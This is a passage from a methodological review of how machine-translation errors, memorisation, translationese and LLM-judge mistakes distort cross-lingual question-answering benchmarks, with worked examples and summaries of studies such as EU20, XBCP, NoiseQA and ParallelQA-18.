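The service can also give one thing two names within the same context. In a sample item from XHotpotQA, a Swedish paragraph is titled *Hork-Bajir-krönikorna*, but its first sentence calls the book *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The question is about something else, but if it had asked for the book's title, a model could have given either name, and exact match would have accepted only one. Barati and colleagues warn that names may also differ between a question and its evidence, in which case a model may fail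 to link them.

Word-matching scores are rough even without these problems. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 564 answers and found only a weak correlation (0.23, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers identically). The raters did not agree much with each other either, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

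### The model already knows the answer

Translated passages often come from Wikipedia, which is also in models' training data. A model that has memorized the answer can still give it when a translation error damages the passage. This raises accuracy on damaged items and hides the translation errors.

*LastingBench* (2025), a study of leaked test data, measured how well models answer questions without the passage. Models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored as high as 0.41 by exact match on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia passages, and 0.35 on 2WikiMQA, a similar set. On MuSiQue, whose questions are harder to answer without the text, the four Qwen models listed scored between 0.07 and 0.12. Barati and colleagues translated HotpotQA to make XHotpotQA, so a strong model might get many XHotpotQA questions right without understanding the Swedish or Dutch.

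In the worked example, suppose the model answers some damaged items from memory and so gets 40% of them right instead of 15%. Its observed accuracy is then 75.2% instead of 72.2%, and the 60 damaged items lower its score by 4.8 points instead of 7.8.

Models seem to recall facts best in English. When Chirkova and colleagues asked Command-R-35B questions without any documents, it scored 58.4 in English, 48.4 in French, 21.5 in Korean and 12.4 in Thai. These are 3-gram scores, which do not compare well across writing systems, but the drop is large. So leaving the questions in English, which keeps translation errors out of them, also gives the model its best chance of answering without the context.

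The effect is worst when the translation has replaced the answer, because the test then rewards models for ignoring the passage they are supposed to be tested on. If the Finnish passage has "peat" where the reference answer is "tar", a model that answers "peat" from the passage is marked wrong, while one that answers "tar" from memory is marked correct.

Barati and colleagues suggest checking each model separately for answers recalled from memory. The tester asks a question with all the evidence, then again with one passage removed. If the model still answers correctly, it did not need that passage.

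### The translation is easier to read than native text

Translationese can also inflate scores on items without errors and make the gap between languages look too small. On Du and colleagues' reading test, the models answered 97.7% of the items correctly with an LLM's translation and 94.1% with the human one. The LLM translation scored higher in all 23 combinations of test and language they compared, but only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. They think LLM translations stay close to the English source, which makes them easier for models than text that a person wrote or translated.

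Another possible explanation is that the human translations contain more errors. This is plausible, since MGSM's professional translations had errors too, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also covers only one LLM translator and two tests, and in both tests the model scores a fixed set of options. Nobody knows whether the effect is as large when a model has to write its own answer.

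Translation can also change how many words a question shares with its passage. Clark and colleagues point out that XQuAD's translators saw each English question together with its passage, which primed them to use similar words in both. A model can then find the right sentence by matching words. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found the opposite effect in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Translating the two sentences independently can reduce the words they share, which models of the time relied on heavily.

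An English question and a Finnish context share few words, mostly names and numbers. But if the translation service leaves a phrase such as "sawn timber" in English, the model can match it to the question even if it can't process Finnish, and the poor translation then raises the score.

The effects of easier text and damaged items on the score can cancel out. Suppose the model in the worked example would score 76% on Finnish written by a native speaker and 80% on sound machine translations. Its true gap to English is 8 points. With 5% of the items damaged, the measured gap is 7.25 points. This is close to the true gap only because the easier text raises the score about as much as the damaged items lower it.

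### The judge gets it wrong

An LLM judge should accept "Sofia Kovalevskaia", but its own mistakes can move the score either way. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on reference answers from existing test sets, all of which a perfect judge would accept. On XQuAD, GPT-4o accepted 92.0%, GPT-3.5 97.7% and Llama 3.3 only 79.0%.

They also used Fleiss' kappa to measure whether a judge gave the same verdict on the same item in every language. The average was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. This probably understates the judges' consistency, since kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-4o rejected one in twelve correct answers, which is more worrying.

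Yeom and colleagues compared an open-weight judge, M-Prometheus-14B, with human ratings. On two sets of free-text answers, the share the judge marked correct was 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points below the human share. On the first set, its share matched the human share for answers requested in English and Korean but was 11.3 points too low for Chinese and 14.0 too low for Hindi, with about 50 answers in each language. The judge agreed with the human raters on 91.5% of answers when the question and answer were in the same language and on 84.5% when they were in different languages, as in much cross-lingual testing. On multiple-choice answers, the judge marked far too many correct, 66.0% compared with 37.9% for the human raters.

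The grading was harsh partly because answers that the judge scored 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 were counted as wrong. People had rated 13 answers that got a 3, and thought 10 of them were right.

If a judge accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

judged accuracy = *s* × true accuracy + *f* × (1 − true accuracy).

If *s* = 0.92 and *f* = 0.03, the worked example's 84% in English becomes 77.8% and its 72.2% in Finnish becomes 67.3%, so the gap shrinks from 11.8 points to 10.5. A judge that is equally unreliable in both conditions shrinks the gap by multiplying it by *s* − *f*. A judge that is worse only on the translated side widens the gap. It would be 16.7 points if *s* were 1 and *f* were 0 for English, with the Finnish values unchanged.

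Keeping the question, the reference answer and the model's answer in English removes most of the judge's language problem, because those are its only inputs. But models don't always answer in the requested language. In Yeom and colleagues' sample, only 61.4% of the answers were in the right language, though the models were small.

Some judges also read the context. Fu and Liu's prompt gives the judge the context, the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct according to the context. Such a judge would accept "peat" because the word is in the mistranslated passage. The error therefore raises the score, and the item is not counted among the wrong answers.

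### When errors change the ranking of models

Translation errors that lower every model's score by the same number of points don't change the ranking, but the ranking can change when the losses differ between models.

Suppose Model A scores 80% on sound items and 15% on damaged ones, as before. Model B scores 78% and 45%, because it has memorized more of the answers. With 12% of the items damaged, Model B leads by 74.0% to 72.2%. With 5% damaged, Model A leads by 76.75% to 76.35%. The models tie at 6.25%, so the choice of translation service can determine which model scores higher. In general, Model B overtakes Model A when *e* times its lead on damaged items exceeds (1 − *e*) times Model A's lead on sound items.

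There is some evidence that translation errors could change how models rank. In *LastingBench*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.26 on HotpotQA without the passages, 15 points below the best score of 0.41. If 12% of the items were damaged and models answered them only from memory, a 15-point difference on those items would become a 1.8-point difference in the final score. This could reorder only models within about two points of each other, as models at the top of a leaderboard often are.

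Thellmann and colleagues' study is weak evidence that translation errors leave the ranking of language models unchanged. They used a statistical model to predict how eight language models would have ranked without translation errors, and the ranking hardly changed. But their regression gives a translation error the same coefficient for every language model. It assumes a nearly uniform loss, so it could hardly have found a large change in ranking.

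Comparisons with native tests do not settle the question either. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on a translated English exam and on native tests in Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings agreed least for the one open-ended test, but that test is about Swedish people and events, so the difference may come from its subject rather than from translation.

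### When the translator is also the tested model or the judge

A language model can translate the contexts, answer the questions and grade the answers, and one model may do more than one of these jobs. A model that reads contexts it translated itself may have an advantage over the others. If it made up a Wolof word during translation, it may interpret that word as intended when other models would not, so the item is damaged for every model except the translator. If the translator is also a judge that reads the context, it may miss its own mistakes and accept answers based on them.

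The closest evidence is in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair, all three translated every text, and each model graded the translations of the texts it had written. Every model ranked itself first, with an average rank across four languages between 1.1 and 1.2, while the other two ranked it between 1.5 and 1.8.

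Xu and colleagues then had an independent program grade the translations, so the models wrote the texts but did not grade the results. All three models still did better on their own texts than on the others', but the advantage was smaller. Writing the test and grading it therefore each add some bias. The writing bias probably arises because a model that is weak in a language repeats itself in a characteristic way when writing in it, and then does better on that text than the other models do. Of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% contained heavy repetition.

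This result may not carry over fully to translated contexts, because a model that translates an existing passage has less freedom than one that writes its own. It was found in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. In widely used languages, all three models did so well that any bias was hard to measure. A model could plausibly do better on its own translations in Wolof or Zulu, but this is less plausible in German. No experiment seems to have had several models translate the same passages and then answer questions about their own and each other's translations.

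Judge models do not always favour models related to them. Yeom and colleagues built their judge from Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models they tested, and it marked down that model's free-text answers more than any other model's.

The overlap occurs in practice. Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as both translator and judge, and two of their four agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. With all the evidence supplied, however, these two lost more accuracy to translation than the Qwen agent did. Using a different developer's model for each job would prevent the overlap at little extra cost.

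## How much translation changes measured accuracy

Published estimates of how machine translation changes test scores range from a loss of nearly 14 points to a gain of 9, which Du and colleagues found for Tamil. Much of the spread comes from the studies' different baselines. Some compare a translated test with its English original, others with a professional translation or with texts by native speakers. Most of the studies are also small, and several tested models that are now outdated.

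### What the errors in EU20 cost

The largest recent estimate comes from Thellmann and colleagues, who studied errors in EU20, the suite that DeepL translated from English. They drew 651 item-language pairs (such as an ARC question in Danish) from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC. They left out HellaSwag, which has the worst translations, because many of its wrong answer options are deliberately strange, making it hard to tell when the English itself is faulty. Their estimate may therefore understate the damage to EU20 as a whole.

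Eight open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 answered the items in English and in translation, though only seven have results for GSM8K. They gave 4,993 answers in translation. The models were right 73.0% of the time in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points.

To find out how much of that gap comes from translation errors, it is not enough to compare items that have errors with items that don't. As noted earlier, the items with errors may be harder anyway. Thellmann and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed:

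P(correct in translation) = σ(β_T·*T* + β_S·*S* + β_E·*E* + *C*)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. *T* is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, and *S* is 1 if the English original has a fault, such as a contradiction. *E* is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. *C* adds a fixed amount for each language, test and model, so that low accuracy caused by a weak model or a hard test is not attributed to translation.

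When GPT-5.2 marked the errors, β_T was −0.41, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.67. A model with a 60% chance of being right (odds of 3 to 2) drops to 50%, and a model with a 90% chance drops to about 86%. The loss in points depends on where a model starts, so the 6.76 points given earlier is an average over all the answers, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 10.6. Thellmann and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole English questions, each with all its translations and all the models' answers, because eight answers to the same question are not independent.

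Three other language models also marked the errors, and their marks gave losses of 5.6 to 7.5 points. Marks from xCOMET-XXL, the quality estimation program, gave a loss of 4.6 points, with an interval that reached zero. The similar results are reassuring because the markers often disagreed about where the errors were. GPT-5.2's marks matched a professional translator's with an F1 of only 0.55, and the others did worse.

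The loss was larger on questions that a model had solved in English, at 9.0 points with GPT-5.2's marks. This is expected, since translation can hardly lower accuracy on questions that a model cannot answer in English. For a strong model, which solves nearly everything in English, 9.0 is probably the better guide.

The data support only a rough estimate of the loss over all answers, somewhere between 1 and 5 points. The earlier figure of 4.3 points, the average loss times the share of answers with a marked error, would explain about 30% of the gap. But Thellmann and colleagues also used a regression to predict each model's score if every translation were free of errors. With GPT-5.2's marks, the predicted gains were only 2.0 to 2.5 points, and the intervals included zero. The gains were 1.1 to 1.4 points with LLaMA-4's marks and 3.6 to 4.6 with Mistral-Large's. The two methods probably used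 different fitted regressions, since they should otherwise nearly agree.

The counts for the three tests also suggest that most of the gap has another cause. The table's first column shows the average across the four language models that marked errors.

| Test | Translations with a marked error | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 59.7% | 67.6% | 56.3% |
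| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.2% | 72.4% | 59.4% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 39.9% | 78.8% | 60.7% |

Accuracy fell most on ARC (18 points), which had the fewest marked errors, and least on GSM8K (11 points), which had the most. GSM8K may have lost less because numbers look the same in every language. Three tests are too few to show whether errors were the main cause, but if they were, one would expect the opposite order.

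The regression also cannot prove that the errors caused the wrong answers. *E* controls only roughly for item difficulty, because it records whether a model got the English right, not how close it came to getting it wrong. Some of the 6.76-point loss may therefore come from item difficulty. But *T* is the same for an awkward word as for a missing "not", so the loss from serious errors is probably larger than 6.76 points.

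The eight models ranked almost identically with and without errors, with a rank correlation above 0.999, where 1 means the same order. As explained earlier, the regression almost guarantees this. With GPT-5.2's marks, the largest and smallest predicted gains differ by only half a point. Testing the ranking properly would require a separate error coefficient for each model.

### Repairing the translations and asking again

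Researchers can avoid some of these problems by correcting a translation and testing the model again. If the model then gets the question right, the translation error is more likely to have caused its earlier mistake. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* with 1,194 questions from three MMLU subjects. They translated the questions into Spanish with Azure Translator and, separately, with ChatGPT, then gave GPT-4 the English originals and both translations. GPT-4 got 93 questions wrong in English, 141 in Azure's translation and 134 in ChatGPT's, so accuracy fell by 4.0 and 3.4 percentage points.

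Two experts then checked every question that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English and wrongly in Spanish. The Azure translation had 69 of these, and the experts found translation mistakes in 59. After they corrected the mistakes, GPT-4 got 34 of the 69 right. The ChatGPT translation had 57, of which 25 contained mistakes, and GPT-4 got 16 right after the corrections.

Some of the errors are easy to understand. One question asks which of four artists was an English landscape painter, and the answer is John Constable. Azure translated his name as *Juan Alguacil*, using a Spanish word for a constable, but left the other three names unchanged. GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. Another question asks what people meant by the "American multiplication table", an expression for the rapid growth of the US population. Both services translated it literally, and GPT-4 answered incorrectly both times. Plaza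 and colleagues think that no Spanish equivalent exists, in which case no service could have done better.

The 34 repaired Azure questions add 2.8 points of accuracy, and the 16 repaired ChatGPT questions add 1.3. Both figures are probably too high, because the experts looked only at questions that GPT-4 had just got wrong, and a model whose answers vary between runs will get some of those right on a second attempt anyway. Plaza and colleagues acknowledge this but did not ask the uncorrected questions again to see how often it happened. Conversely, GPT-4 got 21 questions right in Azure's Spanish that it had missed in English, and nobody checked why.

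The experiment suggests that translation errors lower accuracy by perhaps 1 to 3 points for Spanish, with translation services and a model from 2024 or earlier. Thellmann and colleagues cite the experiment for an accuracy loss of 6–13%, but its counts show a loss of 2 to 8 points, depending on the subject and the translator.

### When only the question goes through the translator

The loss of nearly 14 points comes from a study that machine-translated only the questions. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when people ask an English system a question in their own language and a service translates it. XQuAD's questions already had human translations in ten languages, and the study used Google's service to translate these back into English. The contexts and the answer spans within them stayed in the original English, so translation introduced no errors into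 the reference answers.

BERT, an early language model, had an F1 of 84.7 on the original questions, 80.0 on questions translated from German, and 71.0 on questions translated from Thai. A native Hindi speaker looked at 100 questions that BERT had answered in English but not after translation from Hindi. Thirty were good paraphrases with the same answer, 31 had become a different type of question, and 12 were ungrammatical or meaningless. In ten, translation had swapped the roles. For example, a question about which market the Grainger Market had replaced became one about which market had replaced the Grainger Market.

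These losses are a poor guide to the effect of translating contexts. Almost every word in a ten-word question matters, but a context can contain several errors that don't affect any question. Professionals also translated the questions before Google translated them back, so the losses attributed to Google include any caused by the professionals' mistakes.

NoiseQA gives better evidence on rankings than the EU20 regression does. BERT and its successor RoBERTa were almost level on the original questions, with F1 scores of 84.7 and 84.4. On the questions translated from German, BERT fell to 80.0 and RoBERTa to 82.1, so the same translation errors lowered BERT's score about twice as much and put it two points behind.

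The good paraphrases that BERT missed suggest that a translation can lower a score without changing the meaning. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) tested this on a larger scale, using short questions about pictures. The researchers translated the questions from English into German and back with NLLB, a free translation model, and average accuracy over 12 models fell from 56.9% to 50.4%. They then trained the same models on questions that had been through a similar round trip. The models trained this way scored 55.1% on the original questions and 52.8% on the translated ones, so the loss shrank from 6.5 points to 2.3 even though the test translations had not changed.

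Much of the first loss therefore came from wording that was not in the models' training data. Some of it may still have come from translation errors, since a model can learn to handle a mistake that the translator makes every time. The researchers also had two native speakers check 200 questions translated from Korean that a model had got wrong, and over 60% had no serious translation error. But the sample included only questions that the model got right after training on translated text, which left out those too garbled for either version of the model to answer. The share without serious errors is probably lower among all the questions the model got wrong.

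Artetxe and colleagues found the same pattern in natural language inference, a sentence-pair task. Training RoBERTa on English that had been translated into Finnish and back raised its average accuracy on machine-translated tests from 77.7% to 82.3%. Its accuracy on original English fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.4%.

### Machine translation compared with human translation

Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, are the most optimistic about replacing professional translation with machine translation, which they conclude is an acceptable substitute. They used NLLB to translate four English classification tests into as many as 198 languages. In these tests, a model picks a label or one of two options, such as the likelier ending of a short story. Where a professional translation existed, they ran three models on both versions. The average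 difference was 2.6 points, and the models sometimes did better on the machine translation.

Their average combines small losses for weaker models with a larger loss for the strongest. On the story test, which has the longest texts of the four, XLM-R, the oldest model, averaged 80.2% with the human translations and 80.1% with the machine ones over ten languages. BLOOMz averaged 78.9% and 77.8%. Aya-101, the strongest, averaged 92.1% and 87.4%, and lost 8 points each in Basque, Burmese and Russian. A weak model gets many questions wrong even with a good translation, so a bad one lowers its score little. Aya's training data may also have included the published human translations, which would make its loss look larger than it is. Either way, a difference of 2.6 points between translations for models of that generation does not show that the difference is as small for a strong model.

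Choenni and colleagues report that existing tests overestimate how well models handle languages with little training text. The overestimate comes from the choice of languages, though Thellmann and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as finding that machine translation causes it. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, BLOOMz scored 63.0% on the low-resource languages in the original test and 54.3% on a wider set of such languages, with both sets machine-translated. The original test happened to include languages that BLOOMz was better at.

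Artetxe and colleagues compared human and machine translation in the other direction, into English. Because every existing inference test outside English was a translation, they had native speakers write a new one in Spanish, with 2,490 items, and then had it translated into English by professionals and by machine. XLM-R scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals, 77.5% on the professional translation and 78.5% on the machine translation. RoBERTa, an English-only model, scored 78.7% on the professional translation and 79.0% on the machine translation. Both models found the machine translation slightly easier. XLM-R scored 2.5 to 3.5 points lower in English than in Spanish, even though its training examples for the task were in English.

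The smallest difference on record is also the least informative, because the accuracies are close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels. In *Cross-Lingual Retrieval Augmented Prompt for Low-Resource Languages*, Nie, Liang and colleagues (2022) used Google's service to translate English tests into ten languages. They checked the method on XNLI, an inference test that already had human translations in Swahili and Urdu. Accuracy in Swahili was 34.00% with Google's translation and 34.07% with the human one. In Urdu it was 33.92% with Google's and 33.87% with the human one. Nie and colleagues infer that the method is sound and should work for other languages and tasks.

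But XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gets 33.3%. The model was guessing, so in the earlier formula its accuracy was the same on sound and damaged items, and the share of damaged items could not have changed its score. This kind of check is informative only if the model first does well on the human version.

### Native texts and rival translations

Kuulmets and Fishel (2023), in *Translated Benchmarks Can Be Misleading*, compared translated and native Estonian text. They made the translated set by running XQuAD through Google's translation service and correcting the answer positions by hand. The native set, EstQA, has questions from Estonian Wikipedia. For both sets, the service translated the Estonian into English, a model trained on SQuAD answered the questions, and a program found the matching words in the Estonian.

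The model had an F1 of 72.3 on the translated set and 70.4 on the native one, although Google had translated the first set twice. Kuulmets and Fishel conclude that translated tests overestimate how well a model handles native text. They attribute this to XQuAD covering similar subjects to SQuAD, on which the model was trained, while the Estonian articles cover different ones.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two sets have different questions, 1,190 in one and 603 in the other, and the 1.7-point difference in exact match is within the usual margin of error of 4.8 points for two independent tests of these sizes. The program that transfers answers between languages may also favour text originally written in English. Measured against hand corrections, its output had an F1 of 91.4 on XQuAD and 83.7 on EstQA, though it was transferring answers into Estonian for XQuAD and into English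 for EstQA. Kuulmets and Fishel, who made the corrections, also ran the experiment in reverse, training on only 776 Estonian items and testing on English. The result was unclear because F1 and exact match pointed in opposite directions.

*El Departamento de Nosotros* (Khvalchik and Galkin, 2020) compares two Spanish machine translations of SQuAD. One was the raw output of a commercial translation service, and the other came from a research project that had cleaned up its translations. Twelve Spanish speakers graded a sample of 50 passages from 0 (not understandable) to 2 (only minor mistakes). The raw version averaged 1.32 and the cleaned one 1.72. The paper's title comes from an error in the raw version, where the service translated "US" in "the US War Department" as the pronoun "us".

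BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, had an F1 of 76.9 on the cleaned test and 72.6 on the raw one. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions with no answer, it scored 68.0 and 62.9 respectively. So cleaning up a translation might raise F1 by 4 or 5 points. But Khvalchik and Galkin do not say which Spanish translation BETO was trained on, and the choice of training translation made a large difference to the other models they tested.

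Researchers trained one copy of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on a raw machine translation of SQuAD 2.0 and another on a cleaned version, then tested both on raw and cleaned translations of the older SQuAD. On the cleaned test, the copy trained on cleaned text scored 75.5 and the other 71.3. On the raw test, the copy trained on raw text scored 74.2 and the other 71.1. Which model looks better therefore depends on which translation the tester uses. The raw test partly measured familiarity with how one company's service translates. This is a risk wherever developers train on translations from the same service that produced the test, which they may do without knowing it.

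### Language, task and length of text

The range is still wide after allowing for the different comparisons, and the language explains some of it. BERT lost 5 points on Google's German translations and 14 on its Thai ones. Aya lost none on NLLB's Spanish translations and 8 on its Basque ones. Results for Spanish or German, which most of the closer studies use, are therefore likely to be too optimistic for a test set in Wolof.

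Translation can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well the model handles the original text. XLM-R, which already handled the Spanish well, lost accuracy when its test was translated into English, while GPT-4 gained accuracy with Kahana and colleagues' translations from Hebrew.

Studies probably disagree about translationese because they tested models of different ages. The models that lost points on harmless paraphrases had all been trained for one task on a fixed set of questions, usually in original English, and they relied on the wording of that set. Du and colleagues tested general language models without such a training set, which did better on an LLM's translation than on a person's. The translator they used was also much newer. If so, the losses from wording alone in the studies of 2020 to 2024 are a poor guide to current models, though losses from changed meaning should still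 apply.

How much a translation error affects measured accuracy depends on the task. In a classification test, a sentence can lose much of its meaning before the correct label changes. Translation errors affect span extraction more and, for the reasons given earlier, open generation most.

Longer texts tend to get worse translations, but a question about one detail depends on only a sentence or two, so errors elsewhere in the text matter less. Questions that combine several passages are more exposed, because an error in any of those passages could affect the answer.

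The items in Thellmann and colleagues' study are mostly short, and its models picked an option or worked out a number, so the 6.76 points should not be applied to a test in which a model reads whole news articles and writes its own answer. Lu and colleagues' 2026 test of search agents uses long documents and free answers, but it reports only the language gap, not how much of it comes from translation errors.

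## Separating a model's weakness in a language from errors in the translation

A model that answers 94% of questions correctly with English documents and 85% with translated ones may be bad at reading the other language, or the translation may have lost some of the answers. The scores alone don't show whether the model or the test set needs to be improved.

The two causes also interact, because the same translation error can lower one model's score and not another's. Most models answered correctly despite the wrong weekday in MGSM's German version, but a model with weaker German might not have. Translation can help a model too. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), a study of Chinese test sets, treats English cues that survive translation as a separate effect from errors of meaning. A language gap is therefore the model's weakness in the language, plus the points lost to translation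 errors, minus any points gained from such help.

### XBCP: the same documents in English and in translation

Lu and colleagues built XBCP (Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus), a test of 830 English questions that normally take a long web search to answer. Because a model can fail at searching as well as at reading, they also ran a version that gave the model every document it needed. In one setting, GPT-5.4 had translated all of a question's documents into a single language. In the other, each document was in a language picked at random.

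| Model | English documents | Languages mixed at random | One language per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.36% | 81.20% | 77.59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.70% | 89.52% | 85.28% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 93.86% | 90.00% | 89.16% |

These figures slightly understate the gap, because English is one of the 12 languages and 70 questions kept their English documents. Without those 70, GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.6% in the one-language setting. The mixed setting is probably easier because questions have about six documents on average, so many still have one in English. XBCP at least has an English baseline, which XHotpotQA lacks.

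All three models read the same translations, which gives a rough limit on the damage from translation. If a translation deletes an answer, a model can only recover it from memory, and memory helps little here. When Qwen had to search the translated documents with a keyword tool that found only 6% of the evidence, it answered 5.2% of the questions. Qwen lost 4.7 points in the one-language setting, so answers destroyed by translation probably account for no more than about 5 points of any model's loss. GPT-OSS-20B lost 12.8 points. Most of that loss must involve its own reading, although some may come from garbled sentences that only Qwen could decipher.

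The corrected MGSM problems provide similar evidence. After Peter and colleagues repaired the questions and the scoring, GPT-5 solved 98.4% of the Swahili problems, so the Swahili text was good enough. GPT-OSS-20B solved 81.2%, compared with 99.6% in English. The repairs narrowed this gap only from 22.0 points to 18.4. However, the English problems are old and popular, and a model that has memorized them will show a gap even if it reads Swahili well.

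### What the ratings of XBCP's translations can't show

Lu and colleagues hired bilingual experts to compare the English originals with 200 translated documents in each of the 11 languages. The experts rated accuracy, fluency and completeness from 1 to 5, and every average was above 4. A 4 for accuracy means a few minor errors that don't affect comprehension, and a 3 means errors that may partly mislead the reader.

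An average above 4 can include many 3s. Zulu had the lowest average for accuracy, 4.10, which could come from 30% of documents rated 3, 30% rated 4 and 40% rated 5. The experts also rated whole documents without regard to the questions. A long document with one wrong name deserves a 4, but if that name is the answer to the question, the item is damaged.

The next table puts the accuracy ratings beside the models' scores in the one-language setting.

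| Language | Accuracy rating | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 4.89 | 89.9% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Spanish | 4.87 | 87.0% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Chinese | 4.82 | 80.0% | 77.1% | 91.4% |
| French | 4.82 | 89.9% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| German | 4.74 | 88.4% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Swahili | 4.52 | 76.8% | 83.8% | 89.9% |
| Korean | 4.46 | 66.7% | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| Japanese | 4.44 | 58.0% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
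| Wolof | 4.18 | 60.9% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| Yoruba | 4.12 | 75.4% | 87.0% | 94.2% |
| Zulu | 4.10 | 66.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% |

Languages with better-rated translations tend to have higher scores, but there are large exceptions. Experts rated the Chinese translations as highly as the French ones, yet GPT-OSS-120B scored 14 points lower in Chinese than in French. Qwen answered 64 of the same 70 Chinese questions, ten more than GPT-OSS-120B, so most of the Chinese documents must have contained the answer.

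One possible reason is that Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to translate proper nouns too, which in Chinese, Japanese and Korean means writing them in a non-Latin script. An expert would rate this as perfect translation, but the model being tested then has to match the names to an English question. GPT-OSS-120B did worst in these three languages and in Zulu. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for Zulu, which uses the Latin alphabet.

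The figures for single languages are also imprecise. Lu and colleagues divided the 830 questions among the 12 languages, so each language has 69 or 70, and no two languages share a question. At 87% accuracy, the margin of error on 69 questions is about 8 points either way. Qwen scored seven points higher in Yoruba than in Wolof, with 65 correct answers against 60, and the Wolof questions may have been harder. Comparing each language's score with the English score on the same questions would control for difficulty, but Lu and colleagues report the English score only for all 830 together. They also ran each configuration only once.

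They conclude that models do worse in languages with little digital text mainly because they can't find the evidence, since Qwen, when given the documents, scored 87.3% in the four African languages and 89.7% in the other seven. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fit this explanation, because its corresponding scores were 69.9% and 80.0%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

### Human translations: the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap

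The other way to rule out machine translation errors is to use human translations. Da Silva and Eicher built ParallelQA-18 from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work in teams and into their mother tongue. It has 559 English articles with versions in 17 other languages, from Portuguese to Fon and Ayacucho Quechua. In the main experiment, five 2026 models answered questions about 150 of the articles. The question, reference answer and model's answer were always in English, and only the language of the article changed.

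On questions that need some inference, the average token F1 was 0.456 with the English articles and 0.078 lower with articles in the 16 languages other than English and Portuguese (95% interval 0.072 to 0.084). da Silva and Eicher call this difference the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap. All five models showed the gap, from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which also had the highest English score. The gap was similar in three runs on 40 of the articles (0.073, 0.079 and 0.070).

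da Silva and Eicher argue that with translations of this quality, the gap mostly reflects the models' comprehension. But their evidence for the quality is mainly the publisher's working method, along with automatic completeness checks and spot checks in a few languages. The professional translations in MGSM had serious errors.

The scoring probably matters more. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from the English articles. A model that reads the English can answer in the article's own words, while one that reads Fon has to choose its own English words, and its token F1 score drops when they differ from the reference answer. The results fit this explanation, since the gap was 0.242 on questions whose answer the article states outright, where copying helps most, and 0.044 on questions about the purpose of the whole article. da Silva and Eicher report that scores based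 on meaning narrow the gap but do not close it.

Portuguese gives some idea of how much of the gap is specific to poorly resourced languages. Models handle Portuguese well, but its gap was still 0.061. Subtracting this from the gaps for the other 16 languages leaves 0.016 on average, and Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese. The subtraction removes most of the wording effect, but also any real difficulty that models have with every language other than English.

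Models can answer some questions from memory, which shrinks the score gap between languages. In a small test with 36 questions and four models, the average F1 without any article was 0.285. The English article added 0.147, the Portuguese one 0.087 and the Fon one 0.006. So the models gained almost nothing from reading Fon, but their scores in Fon stayed well above zero. The gap was also a little smaller for articles older than a model's training cutoff (0.076) than for newer ones (0.086).

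Subtracting this gap from XBCP's would not isolate the effect of machine translation errors. GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.4 points with machine translations, and da Silva and Eicher's models lost 7.8 hundredths of token F1 with human ones, a difference of 1.6 points. But XBCP marks each answer right or wrong, while token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. As shares of the English score, the losses are 10% in XBCP and 17% with the human translations, so on that scale machine translation would seem to improve accuracy. The two studies also use different models, questions and documents, and share only two translated languages, Swahili and Portuguese. Measuring the loss from machine translation would require a machine translation of the same 150 articles, given to the same models with the same questions.

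### Translating part of the set by hand

That experiment is cheaper on a subset. A builder pays people to translate, say, 100 contexts and runs the model on the English, human and machine versions. The drop in score from the English to the human version is due to the model's weakness in the language, and the drop from the human to the machine version is due to machine translation.

This method gives an odd result on the reading test in Du and colleagues' study, where the models scored higher with the LLM's translation than with the human one. They scored 98.8% in English, so by this method their weakness in the language is 4.7 points and the loss from machine translation is minus 3.6. Whatever the reason, the human translation is not the neutral baseline that the method needs.

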